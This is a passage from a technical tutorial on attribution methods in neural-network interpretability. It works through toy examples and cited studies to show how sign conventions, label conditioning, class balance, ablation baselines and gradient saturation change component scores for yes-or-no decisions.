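If the behaviour requires both A and B, restoring A alone does not recover it because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, corrupting A alone does not disrupt the behaviour because B is still intact. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

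Attribution patching gives the same four numbers here because each target is linear in A while B stays fixed. So a researcher who wants the other direction can't get it by reversing the signs. Ablating one component with a large effect and seeing which way the margin moves is usually enough to show which convention a piece of software follows.

### A sign that depends on distance

Even with the target and the order of subtraction settled, the sign can depend on how far the activation moves. Consider a component whose activation is 2 and whose effect on the target is

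M(a) = 3a − a²

The target is 0 when the activation is 0, peaks at 2.25 when the activation is 1.5, and falls to 2 at the actual activation, which is also 2. The gradient there is −1, so gradient-times-activation gives −2. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives +2, the full change in the target.

If we average the gradient over only part of the path, starting from the actual value, the result lies between the gradient at that value and the average over the whole path. The average is −0.5 over the nearest quarter of the path, 0 over the nearest half and +1 over the whole.

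In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) treat integrated gradients for image classifiers as an average over perturbed inputs. They prove that changing how far the perturbations reach toward the baseline can change the sign of the averaged gradient, and infer that a negative sign need not mean a negative contribution. To simplify the proof, they assume that the output depends on each pixel through a wave of a single frequency. The proof therefore shows that reversals can happen, but doesn't estimate how often they do.

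Their remedy is to square the gradients before averaging, which also stops positive and negative values from cancelling. In a test that deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs in order of importance, squaring improved the result for integrated gradients from 0.182 to 0.168, where lower is better. Squaring has a serious drawback for a yes-or-no decision, because a squared gradient can't distinguish a push toward yes from a push toward no.

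The opposite signs in the example are both correct because they describe different changes to the activation. Lowering it slightly from 2 would raise the target, but setting it to zero would lower the target.

### Toward yes, the correct answer or the answer given

All the scores on the margin so far have been *fixed-direction scores*: a positive value means a push toward yes, whatever the correct answer is. Researchers often want to know instead whether a component helped. They can then use a *label-conditioned score*, which counts a push toward a chosen label as positive. If y is +1 when the label is yes and −1 when it is no,

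label-conditioned score = y × fixed-direction score

The label can be the correct answer or the answer the model gave. Both choices give the same score when the model is right and scores with opposite signs when it is wrong.

In the toy model, m = e + f, and with zero baselines the fixed-direction scores are e and f. Case D is the false positive.

| Case | Correct answer | Model's answer | e toward yes | e toward correct | e toward answer given | f toward yes | f toward correct | f toward answer given |
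|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | yes | yes | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | no | no | −2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | no | yes | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | | | −0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average score of component f is 1, 0 or 0.5, depending on which answer it is measured toward. Its score toward yes is the same in every case, which makes its constant lean easy to see. Its score toward the correct answer is positive in two cases and negative in two, and averages zero. The evidence component e, by contrast, has a slightly negative average toward yes but an average of 1 toward the correct answer.

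Cases B and D have identical activations, so any score computed from the model alone must be the same in both. But the scores toward the correct answer change from −0.5 to 0.5 for e and from 1 to −1 for f, because a label-conditioned score depends on the correct answer as well as the model.

The two scores toward the answer given always add up to the size of the margin. This sum is positive whether the model is right or wrong, so it can't be used to detect errors. If the scores are instead computed toward the correct answer, their sum is negative exactly when the model is wrong, as in case D, where it is −0.5. At least one component must then have a negative score, but this doesn't establish that the component caused the error, which a later section discusses.

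*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) includes an analysis in which a positive contribution favours the option the model chose. Freedman and Toni asked language models to choose between two options, A and B, such as two drugs that differ in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict each model's choices from these attributes. Each attribute's contribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute, and it is positive if it favours A. For this analysis, they reversed the sign when the model chose B.

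Suppose efficacy contributes +1.2 and safety −0.8, and the model chooses B. Reversing the signs gives efficacy −1.2 and safety +0.8, so safety best accounts for the choice. Selecting the attribute with the largest absolute value would have picked efficacy, which favoured the rejected option.

Freedman and Toni's main analysis orients contributions toward the choice that the regression *predicts*. The prediction matched the model's actual choice about 80% of the time, so orienting toward the actual choice would reverse the signs on roughly a fifth of the responses. Contributions could not be oriented toward a correct answer, because Freedman and Toni designed the problems not to have one. Their contributions belong to attributes in the prompt rather than components inside the model, but the sign is calculated the same way.

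Some scores depend on the label even though their formulas don't explicitly multiply by y. Zhang and Nanda divide each patching effect by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full restoration. This divisor is positive when the clean answer is yes and negative when it is no. Suppose the margin is 2 for the yes run and −2 for the no run. If the clean answer is yes, a patch that moves the margin from −2 to 0 scores 2/4 = 0.5. If the clean answer is no, a patch that moves it from 2 to 0 scores −2/−4 = 0.5. A positive score therefore means a push toward the clean answer, whether that is yes or no. A loss computed from the correct answer also depends on the label, but its sign is reversed because a push toward the correct answer lowers the loss.

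### The balance of yes and no in the data

Component f averages zero toward the correct answer because half of the correct answers are yes. More generally, let a component push c toward yes on every question, and let p be the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. Its label-conditioned score is c on those questions and −c on the others, so its average is

cp − c(1 − p) = c(2p − 1)

On balanced data the average score is zero, however large the push c is. When the correct answer is yes for 80% of the items (p = 0.8), the average is 0.6c, and the component appears helpful. In a content filter where the correct answer is yes for only 2% of the items, the average is −0.96c, and the same component appears harmful.

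Balanced data can therefore hide a lean that seriously reduces accuracy. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B lost much of its accuracy to its lean on Bhatt and Ivanova's balanced questions. A component that pushed toward the favoured answer by a constant amount would have an average score of exactly zero if scored toward the correct answers, but 0.82 times the size of the push if scored toward the model's own answers, because the model chose the favoured answer about 91% of the time.

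Label-conditioned averages can also make a component look helpful when it contributes no evidence. Suppose a component always adds k toward whichever answer the model ends up giving. If the model is right on a share r of the questions, the component averages k(2r − 1) toward the correct answer. For a model that is right 90% of the time, this average is 0.8k, even though the component reinforces wrong answers as much as right ones. A later section discusses layers that behave this way.

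Most real components combine a constant push with a response to the evidence. Let u be a component's average push toward yes on questions where yes is correct, and v its average push toward yes where no is correct. We can split these into a part that the two groups share and a part that separates them:

s = (u + v)/2 and d = (u − v)/2

The averages over the whole dataset are then

toward yes: s + d(2p − 1)

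toward the correct answer: d + s(2p − 1)

When the data are balanced, the fixed-direction average isolates the shared push and the label-conditioned average isolates the separating part; otherwise, each average mixes the two. In the toy model, e has u = 0.75 and v = −1.25, which gives s = −0.25 and d = 1, while f has s = 1 and d = 0. If 95% of the correct answers were yes, and u and v stayed the same, the label-conditioned averages would be 0.775 for e and 0.9 for f. The constant push f would then rank above the evidence e, even though the model had not changed.

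Reporting u and v separately avoids the problem, because neither depends on how many questions of each type the dataset contains. Equal values indicate a lean toward one answer, and values of opposite sign indicate a component that responds differently to the two types of question.

### Absolute values and averages

Taking absolute values before averaging also stops scores from cancelling. This gives 1.25 for e and 1 for f under all three orientations, since multiplying by +1 or −1 doesn't change a number's absolute value. The ranking no longer depends on the label or the class balance, but it also no longer distinguishes a lean from a response to evidence, or a helpful effect from a harmful one.

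If we average f's scores toward the correct answer before taking the absolute value, we get 0 instead of 1. *AtP* defines a component's true contribution this way, although its estimates average absolute values.

Signs also affect which components we keep in a circuit. Suppose three components contribute +3, −2 and +1 toward the correct answer, for a total of 2, and we can keep only two. If we rank them by signed score, we keep +3 and +1, and the circuit favours the correct answer by 4, twice as strongly as the whole model does. If we rank them by absolute value, we keep +3 and −2, and the circuit favours the correct answer by only 1, half as strongly as the whole model.

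Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals. They replace it with two measures. Both compute, for circuits of many sizes, the circuit's preference for the correct answer as a fraction of the whole model's, after subtracting from each the preference that remains when every component is ablated. Under the *circuit performance ratio*, a higher fraction is better, so the signed ranking does better in the example. Under the *circuit-model distance*, a fraction closer to 1 is better, so the absolute ranking does better, because its fraction is off by 0.5 and the signed ranking's is off by 1. They recommend the distance for explaining everything a model does on a task, including unwanted behaviour.

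Some components work against the correct answer. In patching experiments, Zhang and Nanda detected two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the model's preference for the correct name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, such components make circuits hard to judge, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can seem to recover the model's full performance.

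Absolute values don't fully solve this. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that the circuit-model distance ignores whether a method got the signs right. The distance can even penalize a method for correctly finding a strongly negative component. That component enters the circuit early because its score has a large absolute value, and it lowers the circuit's preference far below the model's.

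Separate averages for each correct answer preserve the sign, but they can still hide differences between questions. In the toy model, e averages 0.75 on the questions where yes is correct, which combines a strong push toward yes in case A with a weak push toward no in case B. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes two real instances. In the first, a sparse autoencoder feature seemed important for choosing between names over a whole dataset, but it took part only when the names came in one of two orders. In the second, researchers added a fixed vector to a model's activations to steer its answers to questions about gun rights. The average response rose smoothly with the strength of the vector, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved in the opposite direction. The note recommends reporting the variance along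 with the mean, but warns that high variance can have several causes and that removing examples until it shrinks would mean choosing the data to fit the conclusion.

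## Compared with what? How does the baseline change the score?

A different baseline can change the size or the sign of a score even though the model and the question stay the same. Researchers mainly use four kinds:

| Baseline | What the score measures | What it leaves invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The component's whole output | The effect of being inactive |
| Average over a set of inputs | What is particular to this input | Whatever the component does on every input in the set |
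| Matched input with the opposite answer | What separates the two inputs | Whatever they share |
| Learned constant | How much the model needs the component's information | Any output that never varies |

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore want studies to state the baseline together with the scores.

### One error, several explanations

Case D of the toy model is the false positive, with e = −0.5, f = 1 and a margin of 0.5. Its fixed-direction scores depend heavily on the baseline:

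| Baseline | Baseline margin | Score of e | Score of f | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average of the four cases | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Case A (correct yes) | 3 | −2.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Case B (correct yes) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case C (correct no) | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

With a baseline of zero, f pushed the model toward the wrong yes by 1 and e pushed against it by 0.5, so f looks like the cause of the error. With case C as the baseline, which the model correctly answered no, f scores 0 because it is the same in both cases. Component e accounts for the whole difference of 1.5, so e looks like the cause instead.

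Both calculations are correct. The zero baseline shows why the model said yes at all, which is useful when looking for a bias. Without f, the margin would have been −0.5 and the answer no. Using case C as the baseline shows why the model said yes in this case but no in case C, which is useful when looking for a failure to read the evidence. The evidence against yes was weaker in this case, at −0.5 instead of −2.

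Using case B as the baseline makes every score zero because its activations are identical to those in case D. This problem arises only with errors. When the model correctly answers two questions whose correct answers are opposite, its own answers are opposite too. When it gets one of them wrong, we have to choose whether the baseline should have the opposite correct answer or the opposite model answer. Case B has the opposite correct answer from case D but the same model answer, while case C has the same correct answer but the opposite model answer.

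With the average baseline, the scores for case D add up to a negative total even though the model said yes. The baseline itself has a margin of 0.75, so the scores explain why the model favoured yes slightly less than usual, not why it said yes.

### Zero and the effect of being inactive

Zero became the standard baseline in work on image classifiers, where it usually means a black image. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) called it the canonical choice but an arbitrary one, since a black pixel in the original image looks the same as a missing one. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, give the example of a photograph of a Doberman. With a black baseline, the dog's black fur gets no credit and the white background gets some.

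Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared common alternative baselines in 2020, including blurred images, random noise and images drawn from the training data. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) extended their work to tabular data, where zero may be an ordinary category, and found that the baseline could have "a dramatic impact" on how well the scores discriminated. In 2024, Zhuo and Ge still saw no consensus on the best baseline.

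The Doberman's problem also occurs inside language models, and it matters for yes-or-no decisions because a no often depends on something the model failed to find. Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature stands for "this landmark is in Rome", with an activation of 2 on the Colosseum question and 0 on the Louvre question. Its inactivity may be the reason the model answers no about the Louvre, but it scores 0 against a zero baseline. If the gradient is 0.5 and the Colosseum question is the baseline, the feature scores (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, a push toward no.

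A zero baseline can also give too much credit to constant outputs. Suppose f always outputs 6 instead of 1, and the model subtracts a fixed 5 from the margin. Every margin stays the same, but f's score against zero rises from 1 to 6. Zero is a natural baseline for neurons and features that can switch off, but an attention head has no natural zero, so its score against zero depends partly on how training happened to divide constant amounts among the model's parts. Comparing the head's output with its average, or with its output on another input, removes this arbitrary amount but would also remove a genuine constant lean toward yes.

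### An average of what?

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a reference average and the variation around it. Setting the head to zero removes both, while setting it to the average removes only the variation.

Setting a component to zero and setting it to its mean can give contradictory results. One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, responds to the second occurrence of a word or phrase. In a test on 2,000 sequences with such repetitions, setting one attention head in that layer to zero lowered the feature's activation by 57%, but setting the same head to its mean raised it by 7%. Someone who had tested only with zero would have concluded that this head drives the feature. For a second feature, ablating a different head lowered the activation by about 30% with both methods.

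The first head may still matter despite the mean result, because the mean came from the same sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If the head sends a similar signal whenever something repeats, the mean preserves that signal. An average over ordinary text might have given a different result.

For yes-or-no questions, the mix of correct answers in the reference set has a similar effect. In the toy model, e averages 0.75 when the correct answer is yes and −1.25 when it is no. If a share p of the reference questions has yes as the correct answer, e's score in case D is

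−0.5 − [0.75p − 1.25(1 − p)] = 0.75 − 2p

This is −0.25, a push toward no, with balanced data, and 0.71, a push toward yes, when only 2% of the correct answers in the reference set are yes. The sign changes at p = 0.375, even though case D and the model stay the same.

Some findings hold across different baselines. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from its prompt to add one to every sum. Setting the relevant heads to zero, to their average on ordinary sums, or to values specific to each problem always reduced accuracy on the altered sums to 0% and fully restored ordinary addition. Because all three methods had the maximum effect, accuracy could hardly have revealed a difference between them. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whether they ablated whole circuits with zeros or with averages. In image classifiers, *Visual-TCAV* (2024)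 calculated integrated gradients at hidden layers with zero, average and random baselines and got similar rankings, though the scores differed more in the deeper layers. Broad rankings seem to depend less on the baseline than claims about one head and one feature do.

### Building matched questions

A matched pair should change the correct answer while changing as little else as possible. "Is the Colosseum in Rome?" pairs naturally with the Louvre question, but also with "Is the Colosseum in Paris?" The second pairing finds components that carry information about the city instead of the landmark. Components that compare the city with the landmark should appear with either pairing. Mueller and colleagues make the general point that the altered input helps define the task. If a researcher replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

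The tokens in the two prompts also have to line up, because patching normally replaces the activation at each token position with the one at the same position in the other prompt. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so the activation for "city" is replaced with the one for "a", and the one for "in" with the one for "city". Any change in the output then reflects the misaligned positions as well as the negation. Negating a question therefore makes a poor pair, even though it is an obvious way to reverse the answer. Replacing one word with another of the same token length is safer.

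It also helps to check that the model distinguishes the two questions. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied choices such as "he" or "she" and kept only pairs that the model answered correctly with an absolute logit difference greater than 1. This keeps the total difference away from zero, but it also excludes the model's errors. To study a false positive, one can look for a closely matched question that the model correctly answers no, as in case C. The scores then explain the difference between the model's two answers and do not depend on the correct answers.

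If every original question has the answer yes and every partner has the answer no, a component that only tracks which question in each pair was created first can look important. Running each pair in both directions prevents this. Using several partners for each question shows whether a result depends on a particular substitution.

Comparing matched questions cancels out the model's standing lean toward yes or no, because the lean is present for both. It also cancels out anything else the two have in common, such as the activity of components that detect a yes-or-no question. This is often an advantage, but a score of zero then means only that the component did not distinguish between these two questions.

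### Removing information or inserting the opposite

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can change the output. *Deletion* removes information the model was using. *Spoofing* inserts false information, so the model treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs, two labels and one component that determines the answer. If the component's information disappeared, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%. If we instead patch in the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 100%. Suppose the two inputs have margins of 4 and −4. Deleting the information would lower the first margin from 4 to 0, a change of 4, while patching lowers it to −4, a change of 8. The change of 8 correctly measures the difference between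 the inputs, but it overstates what the model loses without the component.

Other tasks can avoid this problem. In the sentences about John and Mary, Li and Janson replace the names with random other names, so the replacement favours neither. In a task where the model must complete a date with a later year, they change the starting year to one ending in "01", which makes every completion equally valid. But a yes-or-no question has only two answers, and the prompt it is paired with usually favours one of them.

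*Optimal ablation* looks for a replacement that deletes without spoofing. It sets a component to the one constant that keeps the model's outputs as close as possible, on average, to the original outputs:

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(output with the component set to a, original output)

Here L measures the distance between two outputs. Li and Janson start from the component's average and adjust it by gradient descent. They prove that no replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average loss is an average of their losses and can't be lower than the smallest of them.

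In the toy model, f is always 1, so its best constant is 1, and using it adds no loss. For e, the best constant depends on L. If L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the constant should make the probability of yes equal to its average over the four cases, about 62%. This requires e = −0.52, whereas the average of e is −0.25. In case D, e is −0.5, which is so close to the learned constant that its score is only 0.02. The score for f is zero because f never varies, so neither component is now blamed.

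The minimized loss has no sign. It measures how much the model relies on a component over a set of questions, and a component that usually pushes toward the wrong answer can have as large a loss as one that helps.

### How much does the choice matter?

Li and Janson compared the methods on the sentences about names. They ablated each of the 156 heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small separately and measured the loss as the divergence from the model's original predictions.

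| Replacement value | Average loss | Rank correlation with matched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Average | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Learned constant | 0.0035 | 0.907 |
| Activation from a matched prompt | 0.0296 | 1 |

For the median component, the loss with a learned constant was 11% of the loss with zero and 33% of the loss with the average. Since the learned constant removes just as much information about the input, Li and Janson attribute the extra loss with zero or the average to spoofing. The median loss with the learned constant was 89% of the loss with matched prompts, so these two methods nearly agreed for a typical component. The large gap between their average losses must come mostly from the other half of the components.

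The baseline also affected how Li and Janson judged an existing circuit, the set of connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand as performing the name task. When learned constants replaced the rest of the model, an automatic search found a circuit of the same size with 29% less loss. With the other baselines, it found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss. The hand-made circuit therefore looks nearly optimal or quite poor, depending on the baseline. Li and Janson count this in favour of learned constants, which is reasonable only if the hand-made circuit contains the important components.

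Mueller and colleagues found less benefit from learned constants. With edge attribution patching on the name task in GPT-2 small, the circuit-model distance was 0.03 for matched prompts, 0.29 for averages and 0.30 for learned constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. But their test also replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from matched prompts, so it favoured circuits found in the same way. They also learned the constants beforehand, whereas Li and Janson adjusted them together with the circuit.

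### Why a neutral margin does not settle the question

If no question is neutral, we might look for baseline activations that give a margin of zero, so that the scores add up to the whole margin. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists one such option for hidden layers, a point close to the actual activations where the model is as uncertain as possible. With two answers, the margin at that point is zero.

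Many different activations have that margin, though, and they lead to different explanations of case D:

| Baseline values | Baseline margin | Score of e | Score of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0, f = 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| e = −1, f = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| e = −0.75, f = 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first baseline contains no evidence and no lean. The second keeps the usual lean and adds just enough evidence to cancel it. The third is the closest neutral point to the actual activations. All three sets of scores add up to 0.5, but the first attributes this total to f, the second to e, and the third to both equally.

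In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that separate diseased from normal medical images. They argue that a baseline should be close to neutral, look like a plausible image and resemble the image under study. They used generative models to produce a healthy version of each diseased image. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where disease can appear as missing pressure, 72% of the integrated-gradients attribution fell outside the diseased region with the best of these baselines, compared with 85% for an image of zeros, 81% for the average healthy image and 83% for a random healthy one. On brain scans, the generated healthy versions did better than zeros, but the average and random healthy images did worse.

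The baseline's resemblance to the input evidently matters, as well as its opposite label. However, the measure assumes that the classifier should rely on the marked region, and the classifier might use something else. The classifier may also confidently label a convincing healthy image "normal", and that image is then no longer a neutral baseline.

### Using several baselines

Averaging the scores over many baselines makes the result depend less on one arbitrary choice. *Expected gradients*, an extension of integrated gradients, does this with baselines drawn from the training data. Geiger and colleagues used 50 baselines for each image.

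Averaging the attribution patching score, (a − a₀) × gradient, over many baselines a₀ gives the same result as using their mean, because the gradient comes from the actual run and doesn't depend on the baseline. With integrated gradients, the two results can differ. On the curve from the earlier example, M(a) = 0.4 + 0.5a − 0.05a², a neuron with an activation of 2 scores 0.8 against a baseline of 0 and −0.4 against a baseline of 4. The average of these scores is 0.2, but the score against the average baseline of 2 is 0.

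Averaging over baselines can also hide useful information. In case D, e scores −2.5 against case A and 1.5 against case C, for an average of −0.5. The average suggests a modest push toward no, while the separate scores show that e supported yes less than in a clear yes but more than in a clear no. For yes-or-no decisions, separate averages are therefore more informative, one over baselines that the model answered yes and one over baselines that it answered no.

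### Activations the model does not normally produce

Attention heads rarely output exactly zero, so a zero baseline can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. An average baseline can do the same. For example, if a head outputs 1 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, which it never outputs. The constants in optimal ablation don't have to be naturally occurring values either, and Li and Janson acknowledge that the method might activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task.

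Patching in activations from a real question keeps each value natural, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

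Grant and colleagues add that this may be harmless, for instance when the unusual part doesn't affect later layers. It is harmful when it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on normal inputs, because the patch may then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Li and Janson argue that almost any change to an internal component creates an unnatural combination, since the other neurons in a layer nearly determine each neuron's value. They think the effect on later computation matters more than whether the combination is unusual.

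Liu and Chen tested this by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to unusual activations. The distance from a patched activation to its nearest normal neighbour did not identify the patches that worked through a hidden pathway, and on the choice between "he" and "she" it did worse than chance in every model. A better test was to force later neurons back into their normal ranges and check whether the answer stayed the same.

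In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of the successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30% for one task, but only with an optimized intervention that Liu and Chen had kept away from the model's main signal. Ordinary patching may be safer than one would expect from the geometry. But their test was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was abnormal, as in the circle example.

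## Why can the score be near zero when the effect is large?

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change to an activation, whereas ablation and patching usually make a large one. If the target is almost flat near the actual activation but steep further away, a score based on the local gradient is close to zero even though removing the component would change the answer. Researchers call this *saturation*. It can occur inside the model or result from the researcher's choice of target, and the second case is easier to fix.

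### Probability as the target

Suppose a component adds 8 to a margin that would otherwise be −2. The margin is then 6, and the probability of yes is 99.75%. Without the component the probability would be 12%, so the component raises it by about 88 percentage points.

To get the gradient of the probability p, we multiply the gradient of the margin by the slope of the sigmoid:

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × gradient of m

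The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only about 0.0025 at a margin of 6. If the component's effect on the margin is linear, gradient-times-activation gives it an exact score of 8 on the margin. On the probability, it gives 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, which is more than 40 times too small. Integrated gradients would give 0.88, because its path from the baseline, where the margin is −2, crosses the steep part of the sigmoid.

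A small score can also be correct when it is computed on the probability, because a modest contribution barely changes the probability of an answer that is already nearly certain.

Within a single question, the factor is the same for every component, so gradient-times-activation and attribution patching rank components the same way for the probability as for the margin. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) compared heatmaps for an image classifier with the probability and its logarithm as targets. The heatmaps looked almost the same for methods that use the gradient at one point, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. They differed for a method that combines gradients from several points, because p changes from point to point. Rankings averaged over questions can differ too, because the factor changes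 from question to question.

### How the target weights right and wrong answers

Many studies use the log-probability of the correct answer, or a loss that is the same number with a minus sign. If c is the probability of the correct answer, then

gradient of log c = (1 − c) × gradient of the margin toward the correct answer

The targets therefore give very different weights to the same questions:

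| Margin toward the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer | Weight, margin | Weight, probability | Weight, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.75% | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| −6 | 0.25% | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 |

When the target is the probability, the average score over many examples mostly reflects those where the model was nearly tied between yes and no. When the target is the log-probability of the correct answer, confident correct answers add almost nothing to the average, while confident errors count nearly in full.

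This weighting is easy to miss, and it can reverse a conclusion, as it does for the earlier example of a component that always adds 1 toward whichever answer the model gives. If the model gets 90 of 100 questions right, always with a margin of 6 toward its chosen answer, the component's average score toward the correct answer is 0.8 on the margin. On the log-probability it is about −0.10, because the 10 errors carry 98% of the weight. Ablating the component also changes the log-probability score by about −0.10, so the reversal comes from the choice of target, not from the gradient approximation.

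The constant lean f in the toy model shows the same effect. Its average toward the correct answer is zero on the margin but −0.12 on the log-probability, because the log-probability gives a weight of 0.62 to the only error, case D, and 0.05 to the confident correct answer in case A.

The log-probability is useful for finding which small change would most reduce the loss. It is poor at identifying the components that correct answers depend on, because a question contributes less to the score as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer.

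Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that the same factor, 1 − p, seriously distorts scores in the related task of identifying the training documents responsible for a model's answer. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. The usual scores use the gradient of the loss, so the tokens the model had learned best counted least. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by replacing the log-probability with the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)].

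In one test that included misleading documents worded like the questions, a simple gradient method recovered 1% of the right documents with the log-probability and 35% with the log-odds. Using only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised recovery to 30% with the log-probability and 100% with the log-odds. The method takes gradients with respect to the model's weights instead of its activations, but the factor is the same. When there are only two answers, the log-odds of yes equal the margin.

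Two objections to using logit differences carry little weight for a yes-or-no margin. *AtP*, whose experiments use the negative log-probability, warns that a logit difference depends on the alternative token, which may be arbitrary when a sentence has several plausible continuations. In a yes-or-no decision, the alternative is fixed. Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks can produce the same probabilities with different logit gradients, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They therefore favour probabilities, particularly for methods such as integrated gradients that are less prone to vanishing gradients, but any amount common to both logits cancels in the margin.

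### A target whose first-order score is always zero

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own output has a worse problem than the log-probability, because its gradient is always zero at the starting point. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also points this out. For two answers, let p be the original probability of yes and q the probability of yes after an intervention. The gradient of the divergence with respect to the margin is q − p, which is zero before any intervention because q equals p.

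Ablating the neuron from the first section lowers the margin from 1.2 to 0.4. The probability of yes falls from 77% to 60%, a divergence of 0.065, but the neuron's first-order score is exactly zero.

One solution is to measure the divergence directly. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, ranked sparse autoencoder features by attribution patching on other targets, then set each of the top 100 to zero and recorded the divergence. Another solution is to use the divergence with EAP-IG, which takes its gradients at mixtures of the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the score then matches how researchers often judge circuits, by how far a circuit's outputs diverge from the model's.

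In one test, Hanna and colleagues had GPT-2 small complete phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with a word for the category. EAP-IG with the divergence found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully recovered the model's performance, while ordinary edge attribution patching recovered about half. Hanna and colleagues are cautious about this result because circuits based on exact patching did not do as well. EAP-IG might have reached high performance by missing heads that work against the correct answer. The divergence also can't show whether an intervention moved the model toward yes or no, since it is positive either way.

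### A flat stretch inside the model

Choosing the margin removes saturation at the output, but a component's effect on the margin can itself level off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 from then on. Let the actual value of x be 2 and the baseline be 0:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
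|---|---|---|
| Exact contribution | f(2) − f(0) | 1 |
| Gradient-times-activation | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 × average gradient of 0.5 | 1 |
| Gradient taken at the baseline instead | 2 × 1 | 2 |

The last row shows that saturation can also make a score too large. If the researcher takes the gradient at the steep end, the straight-line estimate keeps rising after the function has levelled off. The direction of patching therefore determines whether the component's attribution patching score is near zero or too large.

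Second-order corrections, covered in a later section, use the curvature as well as the gradient. They wouldn't help at x = 2, where the curvature is also zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes a reliability score for detecting bad estimates, but it fails here too, because it divides by the first-order estimate and is undefined when that estimate is zero.

### Saturated attention

Attention heads contain a softmax of their own. At each position, a head computes a *query* and compares it with a *key* from every position it can read. Each comparison gives an attention score. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to one, and the head copies each position's *value*, a vector of information, in proportion to its weight.

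When attention is split between two positions, the weight on the first is the sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so it flattens in the same way as the probability of yes. If the difference is 6 on the Colosseum question, the weight on the first position is 0.9975. Replacing the query with the one from the Louvre question changes the difference to −2 and the weight to 0.12. If moving all the attention from one position to the other would change the margin by 3, this replacement changes it by 0.88 × 3 = 2.6. The attribution patching estimate is 8 × 0.0025 × 3 = 0.06, where 8 is the change in the score difference and 0.0025 is the slope of the sigmoid at 6.

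A weight close to zero is equally insensitive to small changes in the attention score. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calculates that a small attention weight w becomes large only after that score has changed by about log(1/w), which is 6 for a weight of 0.0025.

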